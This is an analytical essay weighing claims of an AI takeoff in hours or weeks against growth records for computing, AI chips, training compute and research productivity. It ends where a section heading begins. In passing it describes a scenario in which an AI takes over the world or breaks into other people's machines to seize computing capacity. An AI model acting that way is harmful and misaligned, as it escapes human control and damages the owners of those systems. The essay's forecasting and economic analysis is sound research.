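# Growth rates of computing capacity and research productivity as evidence on fast AI takeoff

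## What does a takeoff in hours or weeks claim, and how can growth records test it?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Most writers attribute it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does work that produces better AI, which then does that work better or faster. Writers have disagreed for decades about how long this would take. Here, "fast takeoff" means the shortest estimates, from hours to weeks. These estimates can be compared with measurements of how quickly computing capacity, algorithms and research output have grown so far, and of the resources needed to keep them growing.

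The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought the first such machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). But his argument includes no rate of improvement, because it doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than its designer or how long each design would take.

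In a blog post of 1 December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability". He explained that "fast" meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant that a single AI project would make the leap, not the world economy as a whole. After this event, nicknamed "foom", the AI would be able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. The post is part of a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, and is chapter 33 of the book that collects it, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

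Yudkowsky was less committed to the number than the slogan suggests. Ten days later, in chapter 54, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. He argued there for speed on the grounds that human timescales cover a narrow range. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations one after another in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, a difference of only a factor of about 10,000. That is a fair reason to doubt that an AI's growth would happen to match a human schedule, but a weak reason to expect it to take a week in particular. The argument also counts only steps of computation and leaves out anything the AI has to build or wait for. A later summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the Yudkowsky view as between a few hours and a few years, depending on what counts as the start.

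Hanson objected most to the "local" part. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so one team rarely gets far ahead of everyone else. In chapter 53 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, he read the claim as over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week, "or sixty doublings" (twenty orders is nearer 66), and called that far beyond what growth economists, AI researchers or the usual historical comparisons would support. He added that dozens of factors speed one another up in any economy, yet total growth is usually still exponential. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect twenty orders in a week either. He had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, two to six orders of magnitude from there to molecular nanotechnology, and then further growth. Their figures differed partly because Hanson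 was counting total capacity to do things, something like economic product, and an AI able to take over the world would need more of that capacity than billions of people have.

### From doubling times to speed-ups

A growth rate, g, is the fraction by which a quantity grows in one unit of time. Doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

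where ln is the natural logarithm. An economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in about 15 years, roughly the modern world's pace on Hanson's figures. A quantity growing at 59% a year doubles in 18 months, the figure people often attach to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Measured rates vary from one quantity to another, but 18 months makes a convenient yardstick.

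Eighteen months is about 78 weeks, or 13,000 hours. Computing would therefore have to grow about 78 times faster than at a doubling every eighteen months to double every week, and about 13,000 times faster to double every hour.

One doubling is not a takeoff, though. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024), which take 15 years at the old pace. Squeezing them into a week means one doubling every 17 hours, about 780 times the old pace. The general rule is:

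speed-up = number of doublings × old doubling time / length of the takeoff

The table applies it to the gains that came up in the debate.

| Total gain | Doublings | Time at 18 months each | Doubling time to fit in a week | Speed-up for one week | Speed-up for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold (Yudkowsky's low figure) | 6.6 | 10 years | 25 hours | 520 | 5 |
| Thousandfold | 10 | 15 years | 17 hours | 780 | 7.5 |
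| Millionfold (Yudkowsky's high figure) | 20 | 30 years | 8.4 hours | 1,600 | 15 |
| Hanson's sixty doublings | 60 | 90 years | 2.8 hours | 4,700 | 45 |

The required speed-up depends much more on the length of the takeoff than on the size of the gain. Going from a hundredfold gain to Hanson's sixty doublings multiplies it by nine, while stretching the takeoff from a week to two years divides it by 104. So evidence that rules out a 780-fold acceleration might not rule out a sevenfold one, and Yudkowsky accepted either. The starting pace also matters, because the speed-ups in the table all shrink by a factor of 4.5 if a quantity already doubles every four months.

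### Growth that speeds up

These speed-ups are averages over the whole takeoff. Yudkowsky expected growth to feed on itself, so that progress would accelerate rather than jump immediately to 780 times its old pace. The shape of the curve depends on how strong this feedback is.

His simplest example was a bond. If the holder spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the holder reinvests it, the total grows in proportion to its own size, dy/dt = my, where y is the total and m is the interest rate. This is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. Feedback alone therefore cannot shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17 hours. The growth rate itself has to rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

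Even if doubling times keep shrinking, growth need not become infinite by any particular date. Suppose successive doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 6, then 4.5 (18 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on). Ten doublings take about 53 months, compared with 180 if each took 18. But the total time increases without limit as doublings are added, so the quantity stays finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last (18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on), any number of doublings takes less than 36 months in total, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of the third year.

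Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, derives the halving series from Moore's law. If researchers who think at a constant speed double computer speeds every 18 months, then researchers running on those computers would take 9 months for the next doubling and 4.5 for the one after. He calls this the naive version and does not offer it as a forecast, partly because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. The series adds up to 36 months. After seven doublings, computers are 128 times faster, and all later doublings fit into the last nine days. The same curve is therefore a three-year takeoff if timed from the start and a takeoff of about a week if timed from the seventh doubling.

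The best-known fitted curve that reaches infinity at a finite date describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), modelled population N with an equation of the form dN/dt = aN<sup>1 + 1/k</sup>, where a and k are constants. The 1/k in the exponent makes the percentage growth rate rise with population. When k is 1, each doubling takes half of the time left before population becomes infinite, which they predicted for Friday 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Population followed the curve only until the 1990s.

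The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster also didn't believe the population would become infinite. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold it in check. No real population can be infinite, so the curve had to fail somewhere, but its good fit to nearly two thousand years of population estimates did not show where. The same caution applies to any accelerating curve for AI. Some limit must stop the growth, but the fit alone cannot show whether that limit lies below the level of a takeoff or far above it.

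### What a growth record can and cannot settle

The simplest way to use a growth record is as a base rate, by checking how often anything similar has doubled in a week, and for how many doublings in a row. Psychologists call this the outside view, which means judging a case by the track record of similar cases and ignoring the details that seem to make it special. For example, people who plan their Christmas shopping in detail underestimate how long it will take, and asking when they finished last year gives a better estimate.

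Hanson applied the outside view to economic history. He counted perhaps four occasions when a much faster mode of growth began, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their spacing and size he projected that another transition might come within a century or so, after which the economy would double every week to month. The world economy would then grow at roughly the pace of a fast takeoff, though without a single AI project leading the rest. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of comparisons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. This is a good objection to any single forecast of this kind. It has less force against the narrower question of whether computing or research has ever sped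 up several hundredfold, because the claim being tested already specifies what to compare.

A growth record is more useful when it includes inputs as well as outputs. A graph of chip performance over time, for example, doesn't show how much research effort went into the chips. Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on successive generations of chips, though computing power doubled faster than the spending did. With both series, one can work out how much research effort the next doubling would take, and so whether AI labour could plausibly supply it.

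Records of how long each stage of the work took also help identify the slowest step. If each generation of chips needs a new factory, a designer who thinks a thousand times faster must still wait for the factory to be built. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his scenario assumes that the AI can make large gains on computing power it already has or can quickly rent, without new chip factories or any other long, unavoidable delay. That assumption can be checked against records of how past gains reached users.

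What no record can settle alone is what happens when the researchers change. Human brains of essentially constant design produced every technological trend on the books. Yudkowsky borrows a principle from economics here, the Lucas critique. In the 1970s economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. The curve had depended on behaviour that the new policy altered. Moore's law, on this view, depends on engineers, and there is no reason for it to keep its 18-month rhythm if the engineers start to think a million times faster and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. (Some of Yudkowsky's readers answered that computers had been helping to design computers for decades, so the trend already had the loop inside it.)

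He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate the danger of extrapolating a curve without knowing what produces it. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second, some 1,200 times shorter. Fermi knew this from the physics of uranium, but someone with only the graph of past readings could not have known how close the reaction was to the faster regime. Nobody understands AI research as well as Fermi understood neutrons, which is as much an argument against confident forecasts of a takeoff in a week as against confident dismissals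 of one.

Yudkowsky proposed stating each position as a curve relating cumulative investment to output, discarding the curves that history contradicts, and then working out what the remaining curves imply once the output feeds back into the research. He believed that most of the curves that imply no explosion would conflict with history, but he left the calculation as an open problem. He expected it to give crude yes-or-no answers to a few questions, and no timetable.

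## How fast has computing capacity grown?

The longest record of growth in computing covers its price. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares the cost and speed of 253 machines, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with those of a clerk working by hand. The clerk is assumed to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar in 2006 bought about two trillion times as much computing as it did when clerks did the sums, or about 41 doublings.

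Most of the growth in computing capacity came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and Nordhaus estimates progress before the war at around 3% a year, close to the average for the whole economy. From 1945 the average was 45% a year. These are logarithmic rates, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about 18 months at 45%. The pace varied a good deal by decade. Price-performance took 39 months to double between 1975 and 1985, but only 11 months in the following decade, the fastest in the series.

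The break around 1945 is the best precedent in the hardware record for a sudden change in growth rate. When relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs replaced gears, the growth rate rose about fifteenfold. A second jump of that size would cut an 18-month doubling time to about five weeks. That would be far faster than any growth since 1945, but a thousandfold gain in a week would require growth about 780 times faster than an 18-month doubling. The pre-war data are crude, as Nordhaus warns, and growth before the jump was very slow.

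No single test suits both a clerk and a Dell computer, so Nordhaus chained several together, from the time taken to add two numbers to suites of modern software. As a check, a colleague had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times faster than the clerk, close to the 410 billion on the chained index. The choice of test matters more over short periods. For example, two tests of the same 30 machines gave annual improvements of 24% and 38%.

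*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) updates the record to include cloud computing and newer kinds of chip. The cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not its speed or price. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that this number was doubling every year. Ten years later he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years (Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months). The two-year figure has held up well, since Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024. Intel and its competitors needed a fast-growing number of researchers to sustain this pace.

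Total capacity depends on how many machines people buy as well as on how powerful each one is. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, which is again a doubling every 18 months.

The speed of the largest single machines grew faster for a time. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on a standard set of equations. The top machine's speed rose from 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, doubling every 13 months. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 billion billion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it still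 led in November. The record therefore doubled about every 19 months from November 2006 to November 2026. LineShine has 105 times as many processor cores as the 2006 leader, and each core is about 75 times as fast, so roughly half of the doublings in that period came from adding cores.

The TOP500 list has become a poor guide to the frontier. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres, which now take much of the new hardware.

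### The AI record

Most of the data on AI hardware come from the research institute Epoch AI. Of its main series, price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, has grown most slowly. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 21 months, slightly slower than the post-1945 average for computers in general. The growth was uneven because it depends on new generations of chips. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

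Part of the longer-run improvement came from a one-off switch to numbers with fewer bits. Halving the number of bits makes a chip run about twice as fast, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, there is little or no room to go lower.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips grows about 40% a year, which would double it in about two years, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. Nvidia's chips fall between the two, since computation per watt roughly tripled from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024. The most efficient supercomputer in June 2026 was the same one as six months earlier. LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it overtook, but uses 42% more power, so it is less efficient.

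AI computing capacity has grown much faster than any of these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the cumulative total passed 15 million H100-equivalents. These figures count chips sold, some of which have not yet been installed in data centres.

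Sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher because it includes the 2023 rush as well as the slower growth that followed.

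Peak speeds also do not reflect improvements in how well companies use the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown fastest. For the largest language models, it has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year for the growth rate. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the largest training run with a public estimate.

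| Series | What it counts | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Computations per constant dollar | 1945–2006 | 57% | 18 months | Nordhaus |
| Same, fastest decade | Computations per constant dollar | 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months | Nordhaus |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 41% | 2 years | Intel and Nvidia chips |
| World computing capacity | Instructions per second, general-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | 58% | 18 months | Hilbert and López |
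| Fastest supercomputer | Operations per second | 1993–2006 | 87% | 13 months | Nordhaus |
| Fastest supercomputer | Operations per second | 2006–2026 | 57% | 19 months | Nordhaus; Xinhua |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips | Computation per watt | Recent leading chips | 29–40% | 2–2.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Peak performance per constant dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 21 months | Epoch AI |
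| New AI computing | H100-equivalents sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Stock of AI computing | H100-equivalents | 2025 | 3-fold | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data centre | H100-equivalents at one site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Largest training runs | Total operations | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months | Epoch AI |

The growth rates in the table are ordinary annual percentages, so Nordhaus's 45% appears as 57%.

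### Better chips or more money?

Every series that doubles in less than ten months includes growth in the number of chips, and therefore in spending. Chip performance per dollar or per watt still takes between 18 months and three years to double.

Training compute is the product of chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI's fitted trends for frontier models since 2018 show chip speed growing 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Together these imply that training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold measured directly, because different models lack data on different factors. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, longer runs for a third and larger numbers of chips for two-fifths.

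Cost data give nearly the same split. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run is rising 3.5-fold a year, while compute rises fivefold. Each dollar therefore buys about 43% more computation than a year earlier, close to the 49% improvement in the chips themselves. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for the other 22%. Spending has grown faster recently than over the longer period studied by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), who found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

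Nobody can keep multiplying spending by 3.5 every year for long. If a training run costs $1 billion now, one in four years would cost $150 billion, and one in nine years would cost $79 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. The limit may still be some way off. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* cites a case study of Anthropic in which financing looked unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But each further doubling needs twice as much money as the last, which has to come from revenue or investors.

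Growth in the length of training runs will reach a limit sooner. If run length keeps growing 1.53-fold a year, a three-month run will become a one-year run in a little over three years. A competitor that started later could then train on newer chips and finish at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as a soft upper bound. If runs stopped getting longer and the other trends continued, training compute would grow 2.7-fold a year, doubling every eight months. If spending also levelled off, the doubling time would be about two years. It is also odd to extrapolate longer runs into a fast takeoff, because developers have been getting this extra compute by waiting longer for each model.

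### What faster growth in compute implies about its returns

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog revised in 2019, Garfinkel argued that rapid growth in compute, often taken as a sign that very capable AI will come soon, could equally mean the opposite. OpenAI had just reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling about every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if the improvement had taken more compute than they thought, each unit of compute must have contributed less. If compute had been growing faster than they thought, the growth would also be harder to sustain. Garfinkel's default expectation was therefore a slowdown fairly soon, at a disappointing level of capability.

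The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, so if compute accounted for all of the rise, each doubling would have added roughly six points. If compute had doubled only once a year, the same rise would mean 14 points per doubling. Better algorithms also contributed, so the actual gain from each doubling of compute is less than that six-point estimate.

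Garfinkel was partly right about sustainability, since the growth rate of compute for frontier language models since 2020 has been fivefold, not sixteenfold. But the disappointment did not follow. The index has risen by six points a year for non-reasoning models and more than twice as fast for reasoning models. He also allowed that if human-level AI needs some fixed amount of compute, faster growth brings it closer, however poor the returns along the way, though he doubted that anyone could estimate the amount convincingly.

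I think the point about returns carries over well to a takeoff in weeks, even though Garfinkel wasn't writing about one.

A fast takeoff would be too short for a spending boom, so the AI would have roughly the chips that existed at the start. The share of progress that came from growing compute would stop, so the larger that share was in the past, the more progress would be lost.

### What sets the pace of new capacity

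New computing capacity passes through several stages, each of which depends on different companies, starting with chip designers such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia's H100 went on sale in the third quarter of 2022, Blackwell followed in the fourth quarter of 2024, and the next generation, Rubin, began shipping in the second half of 2026. These releases are about two years apart. Designing each generation usually takes longer than that, which is possible because teams work on successive generations in parallel.

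Nearly all the designs then go to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A wafer of advanced chips typically spends three months or more in the factory while machines build up its layers. TSMC then joins the chips to high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In late 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production. So even if existing factories could make it, a perfect new design finished today would take months to reach data centres in quantity.

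Expanding chip factories takes years. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Such plants also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, so its output also limits how fast chip production can grow.

The chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. A new grid connection or power station can take longer than the building, so some developers install their own gas turbines. Chips improve per watt at about the same rate as they improve per dollar, so twice the spending needs about twice the power. The power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

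Because these stages overlap, capacity can double in nine months even though a factory takes three years to build. Companies ordered today's factories and power years ago because they expected the demand. They would not have placed such orders ahead of a sudden takeoff. An AI might shorten these times, which depend partly on human choices about permits, shifts and money, but cutting them from years to weeks would take far more than faster design work.

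### Has anything doubled in weeks?

No series in the table has doubled in a week. Total sales of AI computing grew fastest in 2023, when they increased sixfold, doubling about every 20 weeks. At the 2025 rate, the world's stock of AI computing grows by about 2% a week. It would have to grow 33 times faster to double in a week, and 330 times faster to increase a thousandfold.

Individual products and sites have come closer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 32,500 in the fourth, equivalent to a doubling every five or six weeks. But the H100 was largely replacing the A100, whose sales fell by almost half at the same time, and the total computing power that Nvidia sold rose by only about 4%. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Broadcom shipped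 65% more chips and the chips were more powerful. Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in 24 weeks.

A single AI project can expand faster by taking over chips that already exist. Much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the leading laboratories, and a project with enough money, or an AI able to break into other people's machines, might double its share in days. Yudkowsky's scenario requires this kind of growth, but a project that started with a tenth of the world's AI chips could grow at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, before it had to wait for factories to make more.

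## How fast has the productivity of researchers and engineers grown?

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but recent doublings took far more researchers than early ones. How quickly the work became harder affects how much AI labour would be needed to speed it up.

Economists measure research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it. Companies usually report spending rather than head counts, so economists often divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker and call the result the effective number of researchers. A company that spends $1 billion on research in a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as having 10,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

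A technology can improve at a steady exponential rate even as research productivity falls steeply. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 35% a year, and four decades later 18,000 researchers still improve it by 35% a year. Each thousand researchers then add about two percentage points of growth a year instead of 35.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling of chip density described by Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew by about 6.7% a year, and research productivity halved every ten years. To measure research effort, they added up the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they included only a share of the budget, based on how many of the company's patents concerned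 semiconductors. The philosopher David Thorstad has since used the 18-fold increase to argue against an intelligence explosion.

Bloom and colleagues were testing Paul Romer's popular 1990 model of economic growth, in which a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, and twice as many make it grow twice as fast. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out in the mid-1990s that research effort had risen enormously while growth rates had not. Some economists replied that the extra researchers might be working on more products, with research productivity constant for each one. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single products as well as the whole economy.

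For the US economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. They measured progress in crops by yield per acre, and progress against diseases by the years of life saved as death rates fell. Research productivity in cancer and heart disease fell by factors between 1.2 and 25. In drug development, the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend while research effort grew by 6% a year. Research productivity there had fallen elevenfold by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was fivefold.

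The table uses estimates from the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), which convert spending into numbers of researchers using GDP per person. The main paper uses graduate wages instead, which gives shorter halving times, such as ten years for Moore's law and 20 for new drugs. The last column, calculated from the same estimates, shows how many times as much research effort is needed to keep growth at the same rate after the technology has doubled. Crops have two figures because the result depends on which research is counted.

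| Field | What improves | Years | Research productivity halves every | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | TFP | 1930–2015 | 16 years | 6 times |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 12 years | 1.1 times |
| Chip manufacturing | TFP | 1975–2011 | 16 years | 1.2 times |
| US agriculture | TFP | 1970–2007 | 28 years | 3 times |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 8 or 14 years | 79 or 13 times |
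| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 11 or 21 years | 39 or 7 times |
| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 14 or 32 years | 49 or 5 times |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 32 years, or rises | 3 or 0.3 times |
| New drugs | Approvals per year | 1970–2015 | 29 years | n/a |
| Listed companies | Sales | Three decades | 7 years | 2 times |

The abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is slightly too strong, since one of the two cotton estimates rises. The difference between chips and everything else is more important. Research productivity in chips fell about as fast per year as in the economy as a whole, but chips went through more than twenty doublings in that time, each needing only about 14% more effort than the one before. Crop yields roughly doubled once between 1960 and 2015.

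Economists have two main explanations for the decline. One is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, which Romer has called fishing out. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) discusses the other, the economist Benjamin Jones's idea of the burden of knowledge. Each success adds to what the next generation must learn before it can contribute, so researchers train for longer and specialise more. An AI could avoid much of this burden because developers can train it once and run many copies, but copying it would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

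### Disputes over the measurements

The most detailed critique is *Issues with Bloom et al's “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021). It begins with Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea, which assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold.

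Bloom and colleagues answered that ideas have no natural unit, and that they studied exponential growth because living standards grow that way. They acknowledged that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Whether exponential growth is getting harder is also the relevant question for a takeoff, which consists of doublings, so this objection doesn't matter much here.

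The choice between absolute and percentage growth is a bigger problem for comparisons between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted extra years of life, reasoning that life expectancy rises linearly. Crop yields also rise linearly, but for those they used percentage growth. They replied that a field that needs exponentially more research for linear progress would need even more for exponential progress. This is true, but the halving times of research productivity for cancer and corn still aren't comparable.

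The count of researchers is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues themselves report that counting only the research that patents link to semiconductors lowers the rise in researchers behind Moore's law from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues halve that figure because semiconductor research now also covers things like solar cells and sensors. They then divide it by four because talented people left for software, and by two because the companies have become older and more bureaucratic. With these adjustments, research productivity doubles instead of falling.

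They present this as a hypothetical exercise, and think it implausible that the number of researchers needed per doubling stayed constant. The talent adjustment, the largest of the three, rests on a guess that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th, and that this cut ideas per person by three-quarters. The eightfold figure is based on patent data, and would mean that research productivity halved every 14 years instead of every ten.

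The blog Nintil raises a related doubt about Intel, whose spending dominates some versions of the estimate. Intel may have become worse at research while ideas remained just as easy to find. We cannot tell from budgets alone whether this happened or ideas became harder to find.

Measuring research effort by the number of researchers instead of spending makes less difference. In the United States, the number of full-time researchers grew at nearly the same rate as the spending measure. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number of researchers has grown 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, it grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. In both groups, the number of researchers has doubled about every 20 years.

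But a head count treats every researcher as equally able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that a substantial part of the measured decline comes from the expansion of research. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability falls as the sector grows. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from earnings data that this fall has been substantial. They regard its effect on productivity as transitional, because it would not continue if the sector stopped growing.

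Bloom and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They divide spending by the graduate wage, which should correct for ability if less able researchers earn less, though Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay reflects ability so closely. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to university, so in the appendix Bloom and colleagues also use a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year. With that wage, research productivity for Moore's law halves every 12 years.

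If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the record of human research overstates how quickly an AI workforce would run into diminishing returns, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. Copies may still duplicate each other's work, which is a separate problem.

TFP is the weakest of the output measures. Guzey and colleagues note that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. In the data they cite, US TFP rose by 33% between 1970 and 2019, a pace at which it would double in about 120 years, which seems too slow for technology as a whole. TFP also largely misses free services such as Wikipedia.

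Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to separate the production of ideas from their effect on growth. They find that American companies now obtain more patents per unit of research, and that the link between patents and growth in a company's labour productivity is about as strong as before. The growth that patents do not account for has declined. An essay in Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

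Patents, like ideas, are not a fixed unit, and companies can obtain more of them by patenting smaller inventions. The 2025 version of the study finds little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which partly addresses this problem. Together with the problems of TFP, these results cast doubt on the 13-year halving time for the whole economy as a measure of ideas. They matter less for Moore's law, where the output is a count of transistors.

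Another objection, which applies even to perfectly measured fields, is that progress in any one technology may slow down while new technologies replace it. A study of mechanical calculators in 1930 would have missed the vacuum tube and the transistor, which later made those calculators obsolete. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear.

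The blog post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes a similar view over a longer period. Ideas become harder to find, but people also become better at finding them. Growth has accelerated over most of history, so the second effect must usually have been stronger. The record of research productivity is therefore more reliable for predicting the next few doublings of an existing technology than for ruling out a new one.

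### If research effort stops growing

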